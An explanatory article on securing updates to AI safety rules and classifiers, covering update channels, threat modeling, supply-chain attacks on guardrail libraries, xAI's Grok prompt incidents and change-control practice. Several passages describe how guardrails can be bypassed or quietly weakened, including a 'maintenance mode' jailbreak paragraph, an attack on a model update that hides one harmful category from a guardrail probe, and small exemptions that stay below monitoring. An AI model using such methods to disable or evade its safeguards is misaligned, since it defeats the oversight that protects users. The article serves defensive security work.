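# Securing the updates to AI safety rules and filters

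## What a safety update is and how it reaches users

Companies that offer AI assistants to the public usually supplement the model's training with guardrails to prevent misuse. Guardrails are components that check or restrict the model's inputs, outputs, and actions. A guardrail may be a list of forbidden phrases, a second, smaller model that scores how dangerous each request is, or instructions that the company places before the user's message. Safety rules are the changeable content that a guardrail enforces. A safety update is a change to those rules, or to the models and logic that apply them, in a service that people are already using.

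Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable access. Claude Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new safety classifier, a model that scores text as harmful or harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

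The update channel is everything between the engineers who write a change to a safety rule and the servers that apply it.

### One rule, from author to enforcement

The channel is easiest to follow with something smaller than a classifier. Take an invented service, an assistant that receives 10 million requests a day. Its guardrails flag 0.5% of them, or 50,000. No real company stands behind these numbers, which are round to keep the arithmetic simple. (For comparison, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards trigger on average in less than 5% of sessions, but a session can contain many requests, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing.)

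Suppose someone posts a paragraph online that gets the assistant to answer a forbidden question when pasted in front of it. The paragraph claims the assistant is in maintenance mode, and people copy it word for word. An analyst at the company reads the post and writes a detection rule, a fixed pattern that matches known attacks. This rule blocks any request that contains two of the paragraph's odder phrases close together.

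*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this work begins at Cisco. Software collects new research papers and security posts every night and scores each for urgency. Those with high scores go to an analyst. The analysts write their rules in YARA, a pattern language originally used to identify malware.

Our analyst saves the rule to a repository, a shared store that keeps every earlier version along with who changed it and when. This store can be separate from the one that holds the company's code. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber keeps the rules for each of its assistants as versioned records in a database. A build step then turns the repository's current contents into a package that servers can read. At Uber, this step copies lists of allowed and forbidden intents into a frozen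 snapshot, so that later edits to the draft do not change what the guardrail enforces.

The package then goes out to every machine that screens requests, often through an internal configuration service that those machines check every few minutes. Each machine loads the package and replaces the old rules in memory with the new ones, usually without a restart. A careful company adds tests and a gradual release between these steps, as Cisco does.

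Once the analyst's pattern is loaded, the guardrail checks each incoming request against it before the model receives the request. Uber's guardrail holds every request until it has finished checking it, then does the same with the assistant's answer. A rule applied at this stage affects the next message, even if the rule is wrong.

### What a company can update

The analyst could have used other tools. The parts below differ in how quickly a company can change them and how well it can predict the result. Times given in minutes in the table include only the edit and its delivery, not tests or approval.

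| Component | What it is | How fast it can change | How predictable the effect is |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions the operator places before the user's messages | Minutes | Low: new wording can affect answers on unrelated topics |
| Policy text | A written policy that a classifier reads along with each request | Minutes | Moderate: depends on how the classifier interprets the wording |
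| Blocklist | Words, or descriptions of requests, to refuse | Minutes | High for exact words, lower where a model interprets the entries |
| Detection rule | A fixed pattern that matches known attacks | Hours, most of them spent writing the pattern | High: the same text always gets the same verdict |
| Threshold | The classifier score at or above which the guardrail flags a request | Minutes | High while the models behind the score stay the same, poor once they change |
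| Classifier weights | The learned numbers inside a safety classifier | About a day to several weeks | Low before testing |
| Combining logic | The code or settings that decide which checks run and what follows from a verdict | Minutes for a setting, days to weeks with proper testing | Low: it alters what every other part does |

Detection rules appeal to Swanda and colleagues mainly because they are predictable. Cisco can run a new pattern over its stored prompts and see exactly which verdicts would change. But the rules are narrow, so anyone who rewords the maintenance-mode paragraph may get past the rule.

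System prompts are at the other end. Language models generate answers probabilistically, and *Promptware Engineering* (2025) gives this as one reason edits to a prompt do not produce consistent behavior.

Policy text is a newer option. A conventional safety classifier is trained on thousands of labeled examples but isn't given the policy behind the labels, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that instead take the policy as input, along with the text to be classified. OpenAI uses an internal tool of this kind to change policies in production faster than it could by retraining. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can also still be more accurate.

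A blocklist of exact words is simple, but Uber's lists describe kinds of request in ordinary language, and a model decides whether a message fits a description. Pal and colleagues measured the effects of changing these lists. One round of rewording the allowed intents cut the share of unwanted messages that got through from 9.9% to 4.7% and barely changed the share of legitimate messages blocked. Adding a blocklist cut the share of unwanted messages further, to 2.0%, but more than doubled the share of legitimate messages blocked, from 3.6% to 8.2%. Both changes were edits to a list of plain sentences, and it took a benchmark to show how differently they affected legitimate messages.

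Updating the main model can change how many prompts a guardrail flags, even if the guardrail's threshold stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied guardrails that score prompts using the main model's internal activity. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and swapped the main model for an updated version. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. In the worst case, the share rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The guardrails still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, so testing only the ranking would not have revealed the problem.

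If nearly all of the invented service's 50,000 daily flags were harmless requests, the same fifteenfold rise would bring the daily total to about 750,000. A classifier that reads only the user's text would not drift this way when the main model changes, though it could when its own weights change.

New weights take the longest to prepare. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules a classifier learns from, then produced new training data and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology questions sent users to a less capable model about 85% less often with the new version. Swanda and colleagues allow days to weeks for releasing a new model, and warn that it may block an input the previous one let through.

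They apply the same caution to the combining logic, which is easy to overlook because it contains no rules about specific harms. At OpenAI, small, fast classifiers select content for a slower model to review. Anthropic's logic passes a flagged Fable 5 request to a weaker model. An engineer could change what users receive by altering either arrangement, without editing any safety rules.

### Why rules change while the service runs

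New attacks can appear faster than a guardrail can be retrained. At Sangfor, a security company that sells a guardrail, hardening it by hand against one new threat took from a few days to a couple of weeks, and the team managed three or four new threats a month. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that new attack variants appeared daily. The paper's largely automatic replacement for the manual process still needs 16 to 24 hours. A detection rule or a revised policy can provide protection in the meantime, and Cisco uses its detection rules this way.

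Cisco and Sangfor both sell protection, so they have some interest in making the threat sound urgent. But the Fable 5 episode, in which the pressure came from a government, supports the same conclusion.

Companies also loosen rules on a running service. OpenAI often launches a new model under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns the real risks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and relaxed the restriction in August. Updates that weaken protection are therefore routine, and that alone does not make one suspicious.

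Antivirus companies faced this problem first, when new malware appeared faster than they could release new versions of their programs. They separated the detection content from the program and updated it daily. Swanda and colleagues place AI guardrails in the same category as malware protection because neither can promise immunity and both depend on a fast response. But a faulty content update can crash the computers that receive it, as CrowdStrike's did to Windows computers around the world in July 2024.

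### Why such changes often skip the checks on software

Most software companies require a second person to review new code, and they run automated tests before releasing it. Engineers tend to class a blocklist entry or a threshold as data or configuration rather than code, and data usually goes through fewer steps before release. In some systems, the only step is to fill in a web form and save it.

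Uber sends out its policies as configuration so that it can update one assistant without redeploying the system that serves all of them. But a line of configuration can decide whether a request goes through, just as a line of code can, and it may have a wider effect. Uber's assistants share one central blocklist of common attacks, so a single new entry applies to every assistant.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supplied a public example in May 2025. Its chatbot Grok began to bring up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to users who had asked about something else. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt that violated its internal policies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, and said it would stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. Somebody had evidently been able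 to put new instructions in front of the public without a colleague's approval.

One incident does not establish how common this is. *Promptware Engineering* recommends version control, documentation of every change and automatic comparison of old and new prompts. These are long-standing habits in ordinary programming, so the recommendation suggests that many teams did not yet apply them to prompts in 2025. Uber is a counterexample, since it requires independent human review before any policy goes live. Treating rules as data makes such checks easy to skip, especially when an attack is under way and the fix is one line long.

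### Permitting too much and blocking too much

A bad update can cause false negatives, which are harmful requests that the guardrail should stop but lets through. Suppose an engineer at the invented service means to set a classifier's threshold to 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, but types 9. No score can reach 9, so the classifier flags nothing. If it used to produce all 50,000 of the service's daily flags, every harmful request among them now reaches the model. Ordinary users notice nothing, and users whose requests are no longer blocked have little reason to complain.

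The opposite error is to block legitimate use. Each harmless request that the guardrail flags is a false positive, and complaints about these arrive quickly. Suppose an analyst adds the word "kill" to the blocklist after a wave of violent requests. Programmers often write about killing a process, so the guardrail will block some of their requests too. If the service receives 10 million requests a day and 1% contain the word, the guardrail will block up to 100,000 more a day, twice as many as it used to flag in total. A pattern that matched every request by mistake would be even worse, blocking about 69,000 in the first ten minutes.

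A safety update that introduces a new classifier may catch the attack it was built for but miss an older one and block many harmless questions.

Either harm can come from an accident or an attack. An intruder with the engineer's password could type the same 9 into the same field and produce an identical file. But an attacker can choose when to make the change and keep it narrow, while a mistake often affects a large share of traffic and shows up in the totals.

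Shire and Kim tested a narrow attack of this kind, in which the attacker controls the update to the main model and tries to hide one category of harmful requests from the guardrail. The attack worked for one of the three categories they targeted, in three of five runs. Two automatic checks that need no new labels did not detect it, but a set of labeled harmful prompts that the researchers had kept aside, covering all three categories, exposed the change.

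## Working out who could tamper with an update

The attacker in Shire and Kim's experiment controlled only the updates to the main model. Someone with a stolen password, a job at the company or a position on its network could do different damage, so it helps to work out what each could reach before choosing defenses. Security engineers call this threat modeling. It is fairly quick for safety rules because a rule passes through only a handful of systems.

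Start with one real rule and follow it from the analyst who writes it to the server that enforces it. List every point where a person or a program stores the rule, builds it into a package, sends it or loads it. Then add two things that this path leaves out: the outside software that the guardrail depends on, and the data that its classifiers learn from. For each point, ask:

1. Who can write there? Take the answer from the system's actual permissions, since job titles can mislead. Six analysts may write all of the invented service's rules while 60 people and a dozen automated accounts are able to save changes to the repository. Anyone who can grant themselves permission counts too.
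2. What would they gain? They might be able to change one rule, change all of them, or run their own programs on the servers. It also matters how many users the change would reach and whether the next update would overwrite it.
3. What trace would they leave? There is usually some record of a change. Check that the company really keeps it, and whether the person who made the change could also delete the record.

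The table gives the answers for the invented service. The service keeps most of its rules in a repository, but it stores its system prompt in a database so the product team can edit it through a web form.

| Point | Who could write there | What they would gain | What trace they would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's laptop | A thief of the analyst's credentials, often through malware | Everything the analyst is allowed to do | Entries under the analyst's name, perhaps a login from an unusual place |
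| Rule repository | Insiders with an account, or a thief who has their credentials | A change to any rule, on every server after the next build | A saved version with a name and time, though the name may be the victim's |
| System prompt database | The product team, database administrators, or an outsider who gains write access | New instructions for every user within minutes, with no build | Nothing in the repository; an entry in the database's audit log if someone has turned it on |
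| Build system | Anyone who can edit or start its jobs | A package that differs from the repository, and any keys that the jobs use | A build log, and a package that doesn't match its source |
| Outside guardrail library | The supplier's staff, or whoever compromises the supplier | Their own code on the servers that screen requests | A new version number and changed files |
| Configuration service | Its administrators, or an outsider who breaks in | A false package for all servers or only for chosen ones | A package that no build produced |
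| Network between that service and the servers | A network attacker | A false package if the servers don't check it; otherwise the chance to replay old updates or withhold new ones | Servers running old rules, but perhaps nothing in the company's logs |
| Screening server | Server administrators, or malware already on the machine | No protection on that server, and control over what it reports | A flag rate unlike that of neighboring servers |
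| Training examples | Any stranger whose messages the company later uses for training | A classifier that misses certain requests or blocks harmless ones | The messages themselves, if the company keeps them |

The most urgent rows combine a large gain with a weak trace, because the damage depends heavily on how long a change goes unnoticed. If someone switched off every guardrail at the invented service for two hours, about 4,200 requests that would normally be flagged would reach the model. If a quieter change let through only a tenth of the requests that would normally be flagged, and nobody noticed for 30 days, about 150,000 would reach it. By this measure the prompt database is the weakest point in the table, because one write there reaches every user and would not appear in the repository's history.

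### Writing to the rules directly

At least one large company had a database like this open to outsiders. The consulting firm McKinsey runs an internal AI assistant called Lilli for its more than 43,000 employees. On February 28, 2026, an automated agent from CodeWall, a security-testing startup, found that it could read and write to Lilli's production database without logging in. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent could access 46.5 million chat messages. It also found 95 configurations of prompts and models, covering 12 types of model, which showed Lilli's guardrails.

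Lilli's system prompts, which determined what the assistant would refuse, were in the database that the agent could write to. An attacker could have removed those instructions with a single command, without changing code or deploying anything. D'Angelo argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure Than a Model Jailbreak* that when prompts are ordinary rows that an application can edit, anyone who can write to the database can change how the model behaves.

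D'Angelo notes that the public record does not independently prove every number CodeWall reported. CodeWall's account also does not say clearly whether all 95 configurations were writable, although Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11 quoted by The Stack, describes them as 95 writable system prompts. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out that CodeWall had something to sell.

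CodeWall and its critics disagree most about whether tampering leaves a trace. CodeWall said that a modified prompt leaves no log trail. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, calls this too absolute, because a company that logs database changes or keeps versions of its configuration might well notice the change. Kiledjian had no access to McKinsey's systems and could not say which of these applied to Lilli. Only the company can fill in that cell of the table, and it should check the setting rather than assume that the log exists.

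Kiledjian also distinguishes between the data that testers could have reached, the data they opened, and the data they took away. With safety rules, it is also possible that somebody altered them. CodeWall said it did only what was needed to confirm each weakness, and it did not report changing any prompts.

McKinsey closed the exposed entry points on March 2, the day after CodeWall reported them. McKinsey said in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) that it had fixed the issue within hours, and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party accessed client data or confidential client information.

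The statement does not mention the prompts. Lilli had been running for more than two years, and CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw throughout. To rule out an earlier edit, McKinsey would have needed a complete log of database changes or a trusted copy of the prompts to compare with the live ones. It has not said publicly whether it had either.

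Insiders already have the access that CodeWall's agent found. An engineer at the invented service who is allowed to edit the system prompt doesn't have to break in, and neither did whoever made the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at xAI. Insiders are easier to identify than thieves because the log will usually show the right name, but somebody has to check it. Suppose the engineer exempts one phrase that appears in 20 harmful requests a day. Daily flags fall from 50,000 to 49,980, which is well within ordinary variation, so nobody watching a chart of the totals would have a reason to open the log. If the same engineer administers the database, they may also be able to delete the log entry.

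Ordinary users have no account on any of these systems, but they can send messages. If the company trains its classifier on those messages, an attacker can plant misleading examples among them. The company then has a copy of everything the attacker sent, mixed in with millions of harmless requests.

### Stolen credentials and compromised suppliers

An attacker with a developer's stolen credentials can publish a malicious update without finding a flaw in the service. On May 11, 2026, at about 6 p.m. Pacific time, an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, an open-source library that adds safety checks to AI applications. The version, 0.10.1, appeared on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install libraries. According to OSV's advisory *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI then quarantined the project.

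Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* summarizes the project's own security advisory on the break-in. Someone stole an employee's personal access token for GitHub, which hosts the project's code. Such a token works like a password for programs acting on the employee's behalf. The thief used it to start automated jobs in several of the project's repositories. These jobs exposed the secrets that the project uses for its releases, and the thief used those secrets to publish version 0.10.1.

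So permission to start a job was enough to publish. A list of only the people who held the project's PyPI credentials might have missed this employee. The invented service should therefore assume that anyone who can start a build job can also write to its packages, unless it has made sure that the jobs can't reveal their keys.

The attacker added about 15 lines to only one file of the library. Whenever an application on a Linux machine loaded the library, those lines downloaded a second program from the attacker's server and ran it. The attacker could replace that program at any time without publishing another version of the library. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) includes a report from Google's open-source security team, which attributes the release to a group called TeamPCP and its worm, "Mini Shai-Hulud". The worm steals credentials and uses them to insert itself into every package they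 give access to.

The same campaign also affected the French AI company Mistral that night. In its security advisory, Mistral (2026) reported that the worm had reached a developer's device and that malicious versions of its software kits were available for about three hours. It found no effect on its wider infrastructure.

Nobody has reported that version 0.10.1 weakened any safety check. The worm spreads to whatever its stolen credentials can reach, so it probably did not pick guardrails-ai for its safety role. But code that runs inside a guardrail's process can in principle change its verdicts, so the same 15 lines could have included an instruction to approve everything. The incident was a credential theft for the project and a supplier compromise for its customers. Customers who installed updates automatically would have received the malicious version without anyone at their company deciding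 to install it.

The harm from the release is hard to estimate. The project saw no requests to its own servers from the malicious version and found no evidence that user data had left through its systems, but this is weak evidence about customers because the malware contacted the attacker's servers instead. The project told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as potentially compromised and replace every credential on it. Two days after the attack, it canceled all API keys for its own hosted services. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 as unaffected.

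Attackers have already looked for publishing credentials in build systems. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) describes how they altered automated jobs in a wide variety of repositories to send PyPI tokens to outside servers. They obtained some tokens but apparently never used them on PyPI, which canceled the affected tokens.

In October 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials to get past two further safeguards. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source library that connects software to AI models. Its version 1.107.0, published on October 21, contained malware and stayed on PyPI for about two hours. According to the maintainers' report, as summarized in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026), the attacker had stolen developer credentials and pointed the project's official release system at a lookalike repository. The system then built, signed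 and published the code there. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them.

Users could learn nothing useful about this release from its approval or digital signature, because both depended on credentials or systems that the attacker controlled. When the invented service fills in the third column for its repository and build system, it should consider what an attacker could do in both places with a single stolen token. If one token can submit a rule and approve it, an attacker who steals it can bypass the requirement for a second person.

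The LiteLLM malware also ran in programs that never loaded the library. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, found that it used Python startup hooks, which make Python run extra code each time it starts. As Neely notes, it therefore ran in any Python program on the machine. A guardrail written in Python could be exposed just by sharing a server with the library. The supplier row should therefore cover everything installed on the screening servers, even software unrelated to safety.

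Tampering of this sort often leaves a mismatch between the published package and its public source code. Garnet Guard, an open-source tool, compares each new release of a package with the previous one. Its developers ran it on 52 malicious releases, nearly all from December 2024 to September 2026. According to Garnet Guard's *A second reviewer for every dependency update*, 31 had no matching tag in the source repository, where a tag is a label marking the code a release supposedly came from. The tool flagged all 52, though not always for a missing tag, along with 606 of 18,181 ordinary updates, or about 1 in 30. These are the developers' own results, and the test could include only attacks that somebody had already caught. Even so, 21 of the 52 did not trigger the tag check, so a company that checks only for missing tags would miss many known attacks.

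A supplier may have suppliers of its own. Guardrails AI runs a hub from which customers can install ready-made checks, called validators. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* describes a separate flaw in versions up to 0.6.7. When a customer installed a validator, the software ran a script named in the validator's description without checking it properly. Anyone able to publish a malicious validator could therefore run code on the customer's machine. This gave a stranger as much power as the attacker had in May, even though the customer might have thought of installing a validator as just adding a rule.

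### Hijacked antivirus updates

None of the attackers so far is known to have switched off a guardrail. But attackers have done the equivalent to eScan, an antivirus product from the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies, using its own updates. Researchers have reported two separate attacks on eScan's update mechanism.

Milánek and Rubín, researchers at the antivirus company Avast, reported the earlier one in *GuptiMiner* in 2024. eScan requested its updates over an unencrypted connection, and an attacker positioned between the customer and the update server replaced the package on its way. eScan unpacked the false package and loaded a file from it. The malware then ran with the same very broad privileges as the antivirus program.

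The attackers used this access to install backdoors in large corporate networks. One kind searched the local network for older Windows machines it might spread to. Another looked for private keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers also installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victims' computers. Milánek and Rubín were surprised to find this in such an elaborate operation. Some versions of the malware added the attackers' certificate to Windows, which then accepted the malware's digital signatures as valid.

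Milánek and Rubín could not determine how the attackers got into position, but they assumed an earlier infection on the victim's device or network was responsible. They traced the malware back to at least 2018. MicroWorld told Avast in July 2023 that it had fixed the problem, but it disputes parts of this account. According to *CVE-2024-13990*, an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), the company says the issue dates from 2018 and 2019 and that it introduced controls then.

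On January 20, 2026, attackers took a more direct route by gaining access to one of MicroWorld's regional update servers and placing a malicious file on it. The server automatically delivered the file to customers for about two hours. According to Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026), the malware deleted parts of eScan, exempted the main Windows and program folders from scanning, blocked further updates, and installed components that could fetch more malware. It also wrote the current date into the file where eScan records its last update, so eScan would look up to date to the computer's owner even though its protection was disabled.

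When Kaspersky's researchers ran the malware on a test machine, eScan's self-defense feature stopped one of the changes meant to block updates. eScan still could not update itself. Its update window showed a message that the operation had completed successfully, although eScan had downloaded nothing.

The number of victims is disputed. Kaspersky identified hundreds of machines that had encountered infection attempts, mostly in South Asia. This is a minimum, because Kaspersky can count only machines that send it data. Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that Morphisec, the security company that first investigated the attack, said all of its customers running eScan were targeted, while MicroWorld said the attack affected a small subset of its own customers.

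Kaspersky describes attacks through security updates as rare, and two cases at one vendor can't show how likely they are elsewhere. But such an attack can be harder to recover from than one that only withholds updates. When a network attacker withholds updates, the server keeps its old rules, and protection returns once updates get through again. The 2026 malware stopped infected machines from receiving the correction. MicroWorld said it isolated the affected servers within an hour and took its global update system offline for more than eight hours. But it could not repair the infected machines through the update channel, and some customers had to contact the company for a patch and install it by hand.

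The invented service could face the same problem if a false package changed the address its servers fetch updates from. Engineers would then have to repair each server separately. An unrepaired server might keep reporting that its rules were current, so the company would need to check it from outside, for example by sending it a request that the latest rules should block.

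## Deciding who may change a safety rule

At the invented service, 60 people have permission to save rule changes, and the service could withdraw it from most of them in an afternoon. It would then need what engineers call change control, which means deciding what steps the remaining people must complete before a change reaches users and making sure nobody can skip them.

### How an approved change reaches users

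Under change control, the analyst's detection rule for the maintenance-mode paragraph would go through six steps:

1. The analyst saves the rule to the repository, which is now the only place the live service takes rules from. The system prompt moves there too. The product team can keep its web form, but pressing "save" creates a proposal in the repository and leaves the live prompt alone.
2. The analyst writes down the reason for the rule, with a link to the post and a forecast of its effect, say 300 blocked requests a day.
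3. The analyst names an owner, who answers for the rule while it is live and decides when to delete it. Without owners, a blocklist fills up with entries that nobody dares to remove.
4. A second analyst reads the rule and approves it. The approval covers that exact version, so any later edit cancels it.
5. Someone other than the author releases the rule. This can be the reviewer, or an automated job that starts only after the approval.
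6. The servers refuse any rule that arrives another way. No employee's account can write to the configuration service. Only the build job can, and it builds only approved versions.

Without the sixth step, the company depends on everyone following the other five voluntarily.

US federal agencies choose their security measures from SP 800-53, a catalog that the standards agency NIST maintains and that is not specific to AI. CSF Tools' *CM-3* sets out the catalog's control CM-3, under which an organization decides which types of change to control, reviews each proposed change and records the decision. An enhancement of CM-3 uses software to block each change until the designated people approve it. Another control, CM-5, has an enhancement called dual authorization, which requires two people to carry out a change. The older wording on STIG Viewer adds that both must be skilled enough to tell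 whether the change correctly implements what the organization approved.

NIST includes the automatic block only in its baseline for high-impact systems. Open Security Architecture lists no baseline for dual authorization. An agency with a moderate-impact system can therefore meet its baseline without either control. NIST (2025) revised the catalog in August 2025 to make software updates more secure and reliable, but did not change the baselines.

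### xAI's three incidents

Grok, xAI's chatbot, misbehaved publicly three times in 2025 after a change to its instructions. Most of the details come from xAI's own statements.

In February, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help. xAI reverted it once users pointed it out. Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working, since users had been able to read the prompt, but they found the line only after it had affected Grok's answers. Requiring a second person's approval would probably have prevented the change, because the employee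 apparently meant well and had no reason to get around the requirement.

If a company requires approval only for prompt edits, staff may still be able to change its chatbot's answers by other means without approval. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspects that xAI also adjusts Grok in other ways, such as further training.

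By May, xAI had a review process for prompt changes. In a statement on Grok's "white genocide" replies, printed by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had circumvented this process to make an unauthorized change at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. xAI did not name the person or explain how they did it. They may have written directly to the live prompt, approved their own change or used an administrator's override. None of these would work if the live system accepted only prompts that a second person had approved, and if no single person could switch that check off. xAI promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

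The July incident began with a change to code. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI released an update "to an upstream code path", which added outdated instructions to the ones Grok was following. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The invented service would receive about 6.7 million requests in that time.

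One of the old instructions described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another required it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI had to run experiments to find which lines were responsible.

xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed the July update. A reviewer could easily have approved it, because a change to code may not show the text that the code will later insert. The missing control was a check on the finished instructions. At the invented service, the build step could assemble the system prompt exactly as the model will receive it and show the reviewer every difference from the last approved version. Even a reviewer who saw nothing wrong with the old lines would have noticed that a code update was changing the prompt.

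The May and July changes both went live late at night in California. NIST's discussion of CM-5 mentions change windows, which allow changes only at specified times. A window during office hours would have delayed both changes until more colleagues were around to notice a problem. Changes that could not wait would go through an emergency process.

xAI's risk management framework of August 20, 2025, six weeks after the July incident, describes no measures against unauthorized changes to the system prompt, as Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, points out. Chan treats the July incident as an unauthorized change, whereas xAI blamed a faulty update. The company may well have such measures without describing them, but outsiders cannot tell.

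### Whether loosening a rule needs more approval

A company that makes dozens of changes a day cannot give each one the same scrutiny, so it has to sort them by risk. One common-sense approach is to require more approval for loosening a rule than for tightening it, because the company cannot take back a harmful answer once a user has it, and because an attacker who wants to misuse the assistant will want a rule loosened. Tightening is also often urgent, because harmful requests keep getting through while a known attack works.

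But tightening a rule can also do a lot of damage. The line the xAI employee added in February was a restriction. Blocking the word "kill" would also stop programmers' harmless questions, and Uber's blocklist stopped legitimate messages. If analysts can tighten rules with little review, they will eventually cause an outage.

It can also be unclear whether a change loosens or tightens safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding assistant, Claude Code, to keep its final responses to 100 words or less. The instruction had nothing to do with safety, and an engineer asked to label it as loosening or tightening would have had no good answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. According to InfoQ (2026), broader tests later showed that the instruction had reduced quality by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems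 and promises stricter quality controls* reports that every change to the system prompt will now have to pass a broad set of tests.

Loosening a safety rule should require more human approval than tightening it, but tightening needs a limit on how many more requests the rule can block. Software can measure excessive blocking before release by running the new rule on the previous day's requests and counting the extra flags. This count is much less useful for a narrow exemption, which changes very few verdicts, so a person has to review the reason for the exemption.

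The invented service could use these classes:

| Change | Example | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Small tightening: at most 1,000 extra flags a day, or 2% more than now | A detection rule for one copied paragraph | A second analyst |
| Large tightening | "Kill" on the blocklist | A second analyst and the manager of the affected product |
| Loosening of any size | A higher threshold, or an exempted phrase | A second analyst and a safety reviewer outside the product team |
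| Unclear direction | System prompt, policy text or new classifier weights | The same two people as for loosening, with test results in front of them |
| Changes to the controls | Combining logic, the list of approvers, or these limits | Two people from different departments |

Software should assign each change's class based on its measured effect and the files it touches, because authors in a hurry would be tempted to pick the easiest class. The limit of 1,000 extra flags should also apply to the day's total. Otherwise, 50 small rules with 900 extra flags each would add 45,000 and nearly double the number of flags, even though a second analyst had correctly approved each rule.

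### Approving a kind of change in advance

A company can also approve a category of changes once, so that its staff don't need permission for each one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer must generally apply to the agency again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, but it can avoid repeated applications by submitting a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

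The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the manufacturer's intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. In the December 2024 version, the FDA asked manufacturers to set the criteria for passing the tests in advance. A plan could also cover changes that software makes automatically.

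One example from lung medicine is Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its developers updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorized with the original device. The new version had to meet the old one's targets for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. The developers kept the patients in the final test separate from those in the training data. They also had to confirm that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

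Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a manufacturer that departs from its plan would generally make its device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency could seize it or seek a court order. In the agency's view, changing the plan itself will generally require a new review. The August 2025 version also covers when a change still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

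Most manufacturers have not used the option so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted plans for 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices the agency authorized in 2024. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

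The hypothetical service could write a plan that lets an analyst release its smallest detection rules without prior approval. Each rule would have to only add blocking, pass the stored tests and expire after a week unless a colleague approves it. Together, these rules could add at most 100 flags a day. An intruder with the analyst's password could then use the plan to block up to 100 more requests a day, but not to let anything through.

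Unlike the FDA, which is independent of the manufacturers whose plans it authorizes, the invented service would authorize its own plan. Anyone who could edit that plan could give themselves permission for almost anything, so changes to the limits belong in the strictest class in the table.

### Executives who control the approvers

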